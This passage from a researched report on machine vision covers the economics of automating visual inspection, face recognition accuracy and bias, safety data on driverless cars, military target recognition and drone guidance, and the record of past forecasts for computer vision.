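In the March 2026 study, which shares several authors with the earlier one, Li and colleagues put the figure at 10.8% for single firms. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, but the few large firms that would automate employ many people.

| Who shares a system | Share of pay for visual work worth automating |
|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% |
| An industry group | 96.7% |
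| A broader industry (subsector) | 98.3% |
| A whole sector | 99.1% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues don't explain the drop from 23% to 11%, but their assumptions account for much of it, so it doesn't mean that machine vision got worse or more expensive between the two studies. They adjusted the same IBM project for higher salaries, which raised the engineering cost to $3.49 million over five years. They also assumed six rounds of retraining a year, each with fresh data, where the earlier study assumed one. Over five years, the discounted cost of data is therefore about 28 times the cost of one training set, compared with about 5.5 times in the earlier study.

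In the later study, each part of a task also needs a separate model. Checking a light truck, for instance, involves about 20 questions, such as whether there is enough oil. If a driver is allowed to make mistakes on 5% of trucks, each of the 20 models can be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Li and colleagues count only the visual share of a task, because a camera can't listen to the truck's engine. Counting only that share lowers the savings available to pay for each system.

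One change works in the other direction. The earlier study allowed only full replacement, while the later one lets a firm automate part of a task, and 8.4 of the 10.8 points come from partial automation. To work out how much time a partial system saves, Li and colleagues measure uncertainty:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks, H_AI is what remains after the system has looked, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker has finished. Sorting parts into eight equally common kinds starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, or three yes-or-no questions. If the system leaves 1 bit and a worker would leave half a bit, r is (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the system saves 80% of the worker's time.

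This assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The evidence for that comes largely from experiments on reaction and reading times. A factory worker may have to pick up the part and turn it over even when few possibilities are left, so the formula probably overstates some of the savings.

Neither percentage is precise, and the two do not show a trend. Both indicate that most firms are too small to build their own systems, and that sharing systems makes much more automation worthwhile. Most of the gain comes from sharing within an industry group, which spreads the engineering cost over thousands of workers.

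Sharing one system among many firms is harder than the percentages suggest. A supplier has to persuade the firms to buy the same system, and they may refuse to share the images needed to train it. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may also be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound images, although the government database lists both under one task. For these reasons, Svanberg and colleagues thought an outside supplier was unlikely to win more than a fraction of its market.

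### Whether general models have made narrow systems cheaper

A multimodal model could remove much of the fixed cost. The bakery could photograph its flour and eggs and ask a hosted model whether anything looked spoiled, without collecting data or training a network. If the provider charged a tenth of a cent per picture, 200 pictures a day would cost 20 cents. The provider would already have spread the cost of the model over all its customers, and this kind of sharing sharply raises the figures in both studies.

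Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would fully replace specialized ones. One company they studied wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and a general model is unlikely to have seen enough of those parts to name them. They also expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose. That second reason looks weaker now because BabyVision scores rose so quickly in 2026.

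The first reason still applies, though a model may need fewer examples now. SAM 3 improved a lot on specialized pictures after training on only ten examples, and AI-made labels eventually worked as well as human-checked ones for training it on food and drink. A general model could therefore cut the cost of data by labeling the pictures used to train a small specialized network, even where the general model is too slow or unreliable to do the inspection itself.

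Reliability is a more serious obstacle on a fast production line. In 2025, Xi Jiang and colleagues published an early test of multimodal models on industrial defects, in which GPT-4o answered 74.9% of the questions correctly. Current models are much better, but even GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single tries wrong on Humanity's First Exam, whose questions are meant to be easy for people. If it wrongly flagged good parts at that rate, the factory in the example would have about 2,200 false alarms a day instead of 500. Answering exam questions differs from inspecting brackets on a belt, so this comparison only indicates how demanding a 0.5% false-alarm rate is. General models also still often miscount objects, although special-purpose systems were counting teabags in the 1990s.

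These 2026 results measure what the models can do, but the fixed cost includes much more than a model. Somebody has to install the camera, connect it to the machinery, measure the error rates and deal with the failures. Even in the bare-bones case, where data and computing are free, the small engineering team costs about $720,000 over five years, 11 times what the bakery would save. The case for general models in small firms depends on whether they also reduce this work, which they might if a baker could set up a phone on a shelf and describe the task in a sentence. In March 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that AI services built for particular industries were generally not yet available. Their estimates assume that firms train a network for each task.

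A direct test would compare a current multimodal model with a specially trained detector on the same production line, measuring engineering hours, missed defects and false alarms. General models have probably already made automation worthwhile at a smaller scale for jobs where a few mistakes are harmless and the pictures are ordinary, such as checking whether a shop shelf is empty. For fast, exacting inspection of unusual parts, they may so far have mainly made specialized systems cheaper to build.

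## Consumer and military vision systems and how well they work

Phones, cars and drones have to work wherever their users take them, whereas a factory can fix its camera in place and choose its lighting. Designers of these mobile systems make the task easier by asking the user to look at the screen, adding sensors that measure distance, or keeping the car on streets they have already mapped. With such help, face matching and driverless taxis now work well. For decades, armies have wanted machines that recognize targets, but their opponents try to make those machines fail.

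### Matching one face or searching millions

A face-matching program turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a *template*. It compares two templates and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the system's owner has chosen, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. It doesn't have to recognize anything except faces, and in many uses people pose for the camera.

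In *one-to-one* matching, the program checks a claim, such as whether the traveller at a border gate is the person in the passport. In *one-to-many* matching, it searches a gallery of stored faces to find out who someone is. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US standards institute, explains why searching is harder. If the person isn't in the gallery, every one of the N stored faces has to get a low score. Suppose each comparison has a chance f of a false match, independently of the others. Then

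chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, a search of 1,000 faces gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, but a search of 12 million almost always does. To limit false alarms to one in 500 searches of 12 million faces, f would have to be about one in six billion. The formula is only a guide, because some programs don't search by comparing faces one at a time.

NIST regularly tests face recognition programs from developers around the world on photographs it keeps secret. More than 350 programs have entered its one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer's program ranked 112th on border photographs. Despite that rank, it missed only 1.08% of true matches at a false-match rate of one in a million.

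A program from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a 2023 test of one-to-many search with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest program came first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, and that errors in searches matching visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how many errors remain.

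In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, said that a search will always succeed if the program is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. He put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten programs, which ranked him first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. Two programs from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

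Outside these conditions, errors can be common. One 2024 program missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. The programs usually cannot tell identical twins apart. A face only 32 × 24 pixels can also get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's.

### What a phone adds

Unlocking a phone is an easy kind of one-to-one face matching because the owner cooperates, holding the phone at a convenient distance and looking at it. Apple's Face ID also supplies its own light and measures depth, which an ordinary photograph loses. It projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, works out the face's shape from the pattern and takes an infrared picture.

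Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at about one in a million. The company says the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and higher still when the user is wearing a mask. If Face ID wrongly rejects the phone's owner, they can type a passcode instead, so Apple can set a strict threshold for a match without causing much trouble.

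Depth also helps against impostors, because a printed photograph is flat. Phones that rely on an ordinary camera are easier to fool. In 2023 the British consumer group Which? reported that it had unlocked 19 of 48 new phones with a printed photograph of the owner. Photographs of people's faces are easy to find online, so face recognition offers little security unless the phone can also distinguish a real face from a photograph.

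### Why error rates differ between groups

A face recognition system normally uses one threshold for everybody, and that threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives separate causes for the two kinds of error. Missed matches often come from bad photographs, such as an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person or one from a camera set too low for a tall person. False matches come mainly from faces that resemble each other, and they happen even with perfect photographs. They can be more common for groups with too few pictures in the training data.

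In one example from NIST's slides, searches for women who weren't in the gallery gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women.

If most false matches are within a group and each stored face adds the same chance of one, the ratios can be roughly corrected for the number of faces in each group. The gallery had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which leaves a ratio of about 60 for each comparison. It had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so their ratio rises from 19 to about 50. The program was therefore about equally bad at telling apart East Asian women and telling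 apart West African women. The uncorrected ratios differed much more because the gallery had far more East Asian women. Such large gaps aren't inevitable, since in another of NIST's examples no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

### When the software only suggests a suspect

Police often use face search without a threshold. The program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, and an investigator decides whether any of them is the person in the picture. If the offender isn't in the gallery, all eight are innocent. Grother therefore puts the program's false-alarm rate in such cases at 100%, and avoiding a false match depends on the investigator.

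Grother rates face recognition programs as far better than people at matching strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, or when a small feature such as a mole rules out a match.

As of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match had been documented in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on suspicion of carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. A more accurate program might have prevented the bad match, but the police already had the evidence to reject it. An error rate can't be calculated from the nine cases because nobody knows how many searches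 were run.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters entering its stores. US regulators found that the system produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using face recognition in stores for five years. Unlike people who unlock their phones with their faces, the shoppers had not chosen to use the system, and they were the ones harmed by its errors.

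### Driverless taxis in mapped cities

A driverless car has to find the lane, read signals, locate vehicles and people, and judge how they are moving. Cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carry cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. They drive on streets the company has already mapped, and can contact a remote centre for advice from a person.

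Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The difference varied a lot by type of crash:

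| Type of crash with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. That may explain why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

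Waymo produced the comparison itself, so its assumptions need checking. The human figures come from police reports, and police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo therefore raised the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

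The result for serious injuries uses no such correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, against an expected 58. By a rough calculation, that count is consistent with a true average anywhere from one to nine, so the reduction is probably at least 85%. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because at the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over this distance.

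Waymo adjusted the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excluded freeways. But according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on those streets, though they provide little evidence about how they would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

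### What crash statistics leave out

A self-driving car can make a dangerous mistake without hitting anything. By early December 2025, schools in Austin had counted 20 times that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update their software, but more incidents followed.

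NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software had detected enough to stop the car, and it sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

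Waymo's recall in May 2026 concerned a mistake of judgement. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported that one of its cars detected flood water it might not be able to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but kept going. As an interim remedy for 3,791 driving systems, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This made the cars safer by narrowing their task, before Waymo had improved the software's judgement.

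### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes in many more places than Waymo serves, but a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and now relies only on cameras. Elon Musk, who runs the company, argues that people drive with their eyes and that roads suit drivers who see. Cameras are also much cheaper than lidar.

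NHTSA has doubts about how well Tesla's FSD works when its cameras' view is poor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or material in the air. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

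NHTSA gives no mileage for the nine crashes and suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have hidden others, so the count can't be used to show that FSD is more dangerous than Waymo or human drivers. A more specific worry is that FSD doesn't detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. A supervising driver can help only if the warning comes early enough, and may not be paying much attention after months of watching the car drive well. Lidar and radar provide independent data when sunlight blinds a camera, though they don't solve every problem.

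Musk points out that people drive without lidar, so cameras could in principle be enough for self-driving cars. But current software may not be able to get as much from a camera as a brain gets from a pair of eyes.

### Why a safer driver may still see less well than a person

Waymo's record measures crashes, and poor eyesight is only one cause of those. People also crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, so the record doesn't by itself show that machines see as well as people, even on the road.

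Suppose a driver notices 99.9% of hazards while looking at the road but looks away 2% of the time, and so misses about 2.1% of hazards overall. A machine that notices only 99% but never looks away misses 1%. The machine would probably crash less often, even though it recognizes hazards less well than the driver does while looking.

A Waymo car also has a different task from a human driver. Its lidar measures distances that a person has to infer, and its map shows where to expect traffic lights. Its operator can keep it off roads that might flood. It doesn't need to recognize a stone axe or understand why people are laughing at a man on a scale. Waymo's cars are good evidence that narrow vision is useful long before general vision exists, but weaker evidence that driving needs no general intelligence, because people still set the cars' operating limits and answer some of their requests for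 help.

### Recognizing military targets

Armed forces have worked on *automatic target recognition*, in which machines detect and identify military objects, since long before modern neural networks. The task looks narrow, since a program may need to recognize only a short list of vehicles whose shapes are well known. It can also use radar or heat as well as visible light.

High scores on the best-known public test of military vision systems can be misleading. The test uses radar images of tanks and other vehicles that the US military took in the 1990s for a programme called MSTAR. Neural networks later identified ten types of vehicle in these images with about 99% accuracy, but the test images closely resembled the training images, and the background gave clues to the vehicle. In 2023 Weijie Li and colleagues reported that networks trained on MSTAR were partly learning to use the ground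 around the target.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experiment that failed in a similar way. A program was trained to find a single missile in pictures taken at a slant. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, though it still appeared confident. Simpson blamed the training data. An air force can't avoid such changes of angle, because it has to take pictures from wherever it can fly.

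### Project Maven and human analysts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The first goal was to detect vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018. Much of it later moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images for the US government.

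Maven now also refers to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows detections on a map alongside other intelligence. In 2025 NATO bought a version, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its own contract to about $1.3 billion. The system's spread shows that commanders find it useful, but adoption is not a measure of how well its vision works, because the software also combines reports, tracks decisions and passes messages.

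The most informative published comparison with people is in a February 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. She reported that human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and below 30% for Maven in snow. The report doesn't include false-alarm rates or how long people had to look, and newer models may well do better.

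A program that does worse than an analyst on each picture can still find more tanks. Suppose analysts have time for only a tenth of the video. If they catch 84% of the tanks in that part, they find 8.4% of all the tanks. A program that processes all the video might flag 60% of the tanks, and if the analysts confirmed 84% of those, they would find about 50%. This works only if false alarms don't take up all their time.

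Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the same corps, using Maven, had matched the output of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. This is a large gain in speed and staffing, but it doesn't show how often the staff identified targets correctly.

### Drones that lose their radio link

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming can break the link, often in the last part of the flight. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British institute RUSI estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming.

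Some drones now carry software that can finish the flight if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot picks an object on the screen while the link still works, and the software keeps that object in view and steers towards it. This is mostly tracking, which is much easier than recognition. The software doesn't have to identify a tank, because the pilot has already picked the target, and it has to follow the target only briefly. It can still lose an object that disappears behind smoke or trees, or switch to something similar nearby.

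Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, each success would take an average of fewer than 1.5 drones, down from 5–10. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, and better pilots or easier targets could explain part of the gain. But buyers evidently believe the guidance helps. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

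Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jamming can't affect. The fibre limits where a drone can go, but it keeps a person in control throughout. The popularity of these drones suggests many units still prefer a human pilot when they can have one.

### What an enemy changes

Military targets are often deliberately disguised, unlike scratches on a metal part. Soldiers have long used camouflage and decoys, which can fool people as well as vision systems. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles onto wooden copies of rocket launchers.

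Vision systems can also be defeated by tricks that would fool hardly anyone. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who tried to reach a robot that had been learning to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the Marines. It had apparently learned what people look like when they walk, which was not enough once they had a reason to move differently.

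In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that this made it hard for many vision programs to recognize the aircraft. Developers can add pictures of aircraft covered in tyres to the training data, but the other side can then try something else. Average accuracy measured before a war may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy a year into it.

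Training images are also scarce because armies hide their newest equipment, so it can't be photographed from every angle. For its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukraine reportedly trained software on old Soviet bombers in one of its museums, which was possible because both countries had inherited the same types of aircraft. Computer-generated images can fill some gaps, but they may leave out the mud, netting and damage that change how equipment looks in the field.

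Errors have more serious consequences in military use than in a factory. A false alarm may waste a minute if an analyst checks it, but it may kill someone if a weapon acts on it. Suppose an area contains ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, and a program detects 60% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It will report about six tanks and ten civilian vehicles. An analyst might find this list useful, but a weapon that attacked everything on it would attack more civilian vehicles than tanks.

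Soldiers may accept low accuracy when the alternative is worse. A jammed drone without guidance is probably lost, so for the pilot, even a tracker that works half the time is a large improvement. But a family in a nearby house is safer if the drone crashes in a field than if its tracker picks the wrong target.

### Objections from law and from testing

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and strictly limit the rest.

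Legal status is hard for a vision system to judge because it often doesn't depend on appearance. Detecting trucks and people more accurately would leave most of this problem unsolved. The same pickup truck can carry fighters one day and a family the next. Recognizing a surrender may require interpreting a small gesture in a confusing scene, and current models were worst at this kind of social understanding in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

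One of the two main arguments in defence of these weapons is that a person still makes the legal judgement. US policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a Ukrainian pilot who selects a vehicle has exercised some judgement. This argument is fairly convincing when the drone hits the vehicle seconds later, since soldiers can't recall an artillery shell after firing it either. It is less convincing when the delay is longer, because a bus may pull up beside the vehicle after the pilot has lost contact with the drone.

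The other reply is that people make terrible mistakes too. In August 2021, US personnel followed a white car through Kabul for hours, decided that its driver was a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organization and had been loading water containers. But the observers saw the car and the containers well enough and misjudged what they meant, so a program that labelled both objects correctly would not have prevented the deaths.

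People who test weapons object on more practical grounds that nobody may know how accurate a system is in the conditions where the military will use it. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test systems that use AI. Test results can also stop applying whenever developers retrain the software or the enemy changes its methods, so testing has to continue after the system enters service.

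The usual argument against waiting for formal tests is that wartime needs are urgent and that Ukraine improves its drones quickly by learning from daily use. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 staff to 46, saying that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Combat tests drones under realistic conditions, but the results are poorly recorded. A drone's video may show that it reached the vehicle its pilot chose, but not what happened after the camera was destroyed. Drones that go astray after losing their link may leave no video at all.

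## Forecasts by individuals and research programmes

A *development range* is a span of years within which a forecaster expects someone to build a system of stated ability. Anyone who wants to use such a range, or check it later, needs to know five things:

- which system it covers;
- how well the system has to perform;
- under what conditions;
- between which years;
- with what probability.

For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that a model will first match the human score of 93% on new tasks made by the rules of Humanity's Sixth Sense between 2028 and 2032. The remaining 20% is the chance that this happens earlier, later or never. A range of 2027 to 2100 would be more likely to be right, but too wide to be useful for planning.

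Stating a probability also lets people score the forecast. The Brier score, a common method, is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the example would score 0.04 if the model arrived between those years and 0.64 if it didn't, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. None of the forecasters below gave a numerical probability, so nobody can score them this way.

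### The summer of 1966

The best-known story of overconfidence in computer vision is about a student project at MIT. In the usual version, told in the mailing-list message *50 years of computer vision*, the researchers thought undergraduates could solve object recognition in a few months.

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, asked the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe each region, and finally name objects by matching them with a list of known ones. In July the scenes would contain only non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with a single colour or texture on each face, against a uniform background. In August the workers would move on to complex backgrounds and surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to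 tools and cups.

Papert named the system, the conditions and the months, but not how often the programs had to be right. The students may have reached the July goal, which was easier because the objects didn't overlap. The August goals were far too ambitious for the time, even though Papert didn't promise human-level vision. Fifteen years later, leading researchers Harry Barrow and Jay Tenenbaum thought that existing techniques could be combined into a highly competent vision system for scenes made of simple blocks, but nobody had yet built one.

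### Predictions from 1982

Barrow and Tenenbaum's view comes from a survey of the field that the US National Bureau of Standards prepared for NASA. Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Computer Vision*, estimated that factories had about 1,000 simple line-scan inspection systems in regular operation but fewer than 50 sophisticated vision systems. He then collected forecasts from researchers, including a list by Thomas Binford of Stanford. Most of them gave a number of years, which translates into these dates:

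| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Cameras and chips that make stereo vision practical | by 1984 |
| General methods for finding shape from shading and texture | 1984–1987 |
| Systems that handle parts lying in any position | 1985–1987 |
| Vision in about a quarter of industrial robots | by 1990 |
| Machines doing about 90% of industrial inspection that needs vision | by 1992 |
| Autonomous navigation and medical image analysis | after 1987 |
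| Substantial progress on general vision | 1992 or later |
| Home robots | after 1992 |

The forecast for inspection was badly wrong. In 1988 a national panel still described machine vision as capable of only "some industrial inspection", and people were still checking parts for US nuclear weapons by eye in 2015. Stereo vision was late too, at least for vehicles. In the mid-1980s a vehicle at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed about two and a half hours of computing for every 6 metres it travelled. The laboratory got close to real-time stereo only in 1990, with tiny images of 64 × 60 pixels.

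The forecasts for general vision have proved more accurate. Gevarter expected "startling advances" in practical systems within five to ten years, but thought general ones were "a decade or more" away. He was right, although only the arrival of general systems before 1992 could have proved him wrong. Barrow and Tenenbaum were more hopeful. They thought it would not be unreasonable to try building a general-purpose system with the techniques of 1981, because researchers had already demonstrated most of the pieces.

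### A military vehicle with a timetable

A year later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set much more specific dates. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes a programme that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. One aim was an unmanned vehicle that could travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h and identify targets at its destination. The vehicle's vision system was to recognize crude objects in simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to maps by 1988, deal with obstacles in complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992.

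DARPA also set yearly goals for speed. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), records both the goals and the results:

| Goal | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 km/h on roads | 1985 | 3 km/h on average in 1985, 10 km/h in 1986 |
| Avoiding fixed objects on the road | 1986 | Achieved in 1987, with a laser scanner |
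| Up to 5 km/h off roads | 1987 | 3.5–5 km/h in trials from August 1987 |
| 10 km/h off roads | 1989 | The same trials, which lasted about a year, reached 5 km/h at most |
| 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | More than 80 km/h in 1991, with a different system |

Three of these goals were met about a year late, and a fourth was met on time. That is a good record for seven-year plans in a field where, in 1980, a robot took about five hours to travel 30 metres. But the tests were easier than the goals suggest. The team chose cross-country routes with no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, and the vehicle still completed only about 75% of its runs. Road following worked only in dry daylight, on roads with clear edges and no sharp bends.

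The wider goal of reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 was not met. In the early 1990s vehicles could cross fairly flat, open ground with large, isolated obstacles, but according to the National Academies, nobody had yet worked on recognizing features of military importance such as tree lines.

Speed was also a poor measure of the vehicles' vision. In the same period, a team in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with a system that tracked road edges and similar features but did not detect obstacles. Puddles or shadows could cause errors.

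DARPA's planners got the date nearly right but were less successful at predicting how the vehicles would work. They expected navigation to need about 6,500 hand-written rules, and vision to need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, though elsewhere in the same plan they put the figure for vision at a trillion. The Munich system used 12 small computers that together managed about 120 million instructions a second, roughly a hundredth of the lowest estimate, because its task was much narrower. ALVINN, the system that passed 80 km/h in 1991, was a neural network that learned by watching a person drive, a method the planners had not foreseen.

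It may also matter that DARPA was setting goals for work it paid for. Unlike an outside forecaster, an agency can move money and people towards a goal that is behind schedule, or choose an easier test route.

### A national report without a date for vision

The *Artificial Intelligence* chapter of the National Research Council's *The National Challenge in Computer Science and Technology* (1988) lists machine vision demonstrations going back to 1950, including reading printed characters, counting blood cells, inspecting circuit boards, flexible assembly and detecting military targets. The council's panel said machine vision was still largely limited to printed characters, medical images and some inspection, and blamed weak computers and immature theory.

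The panel expected robots and military vehicles to have far more capable and flexible vision in future, but didn't say when. It gave only a lower limit for speech, judging that systems able to understand anyone's continuous speech were "at least 3 to 5 years away".

The panel was right that progress would depend on massively parallel computers. It also discussed neural networks, the method that transformed vision in 2012, but in a separate part of the chapter about learning and memory. It noted that researchers had only small experimental networks and no theory of how large ones would behave. The 1988 chapter did not suggest combining neural networks with massively parallel computers, as the later breakthrough did.

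Sceptics can leave out dates too. In 2018 Brooks wrote that the idea of computer vision as a solved problem was "nowhere near the truth". He was right about the systems of the time, but he did not estimate when the problem might be solved.

### Cars without drivers

Around 2000 the US Army tested unmanned vehicles in its Demo III programme. Extrapolating from that experience, NIST's *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* estimated that intelligent driving on roads would take about fifteen more years at the same level of effort, and would also need better sensors. This implied a date of roughly the late 2010s. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

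Companies spent far more on driverless cars than the engineers had assumed, which makes the estimate less impressive than it looks. Without the extra money, the work would presumably have taken longer, so the engineers may have underestimated its difficulty and the spending may have made up for their error. They also didn't say where the cars would have to drive or how safely.

Company leaders made bolder predictions. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to volunteers in Phoenix in 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel, so whether he was right depends on whether those rides count.

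In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. The car would work only within mapped areas. Ford never launched it, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the software. The forecast was wrong about Ford's own car, but its date was roughly right for driverless taxis in mapped areas, since Waymo's were already carrying passengers by 2021.

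In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, once a software update let its existing cars drive themselves. Tesla had none by the end of 2020, and in 2026 the system it sells to car owners still needs a driver to supervise it.

By 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in several American cities, but no company had a car that could drive itself wherever a person can. Some forecasts of self-driving cars therefore look right or wrong depending on whether the forecaster meant a taxi service in certain cities or a car that can drive anywhere. Malik's pessimism in July 2020, for example, is compatible with Waymo opening its service three months later, because he meant a car that could also handle rare hard cases.

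### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near* quotes him more fully. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience, then added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage didn't object. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists.

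Both deadlines have now passed, and radiologists are in greater demand than before. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased the radiology staff at its main site by 55% since 2016, to 400.

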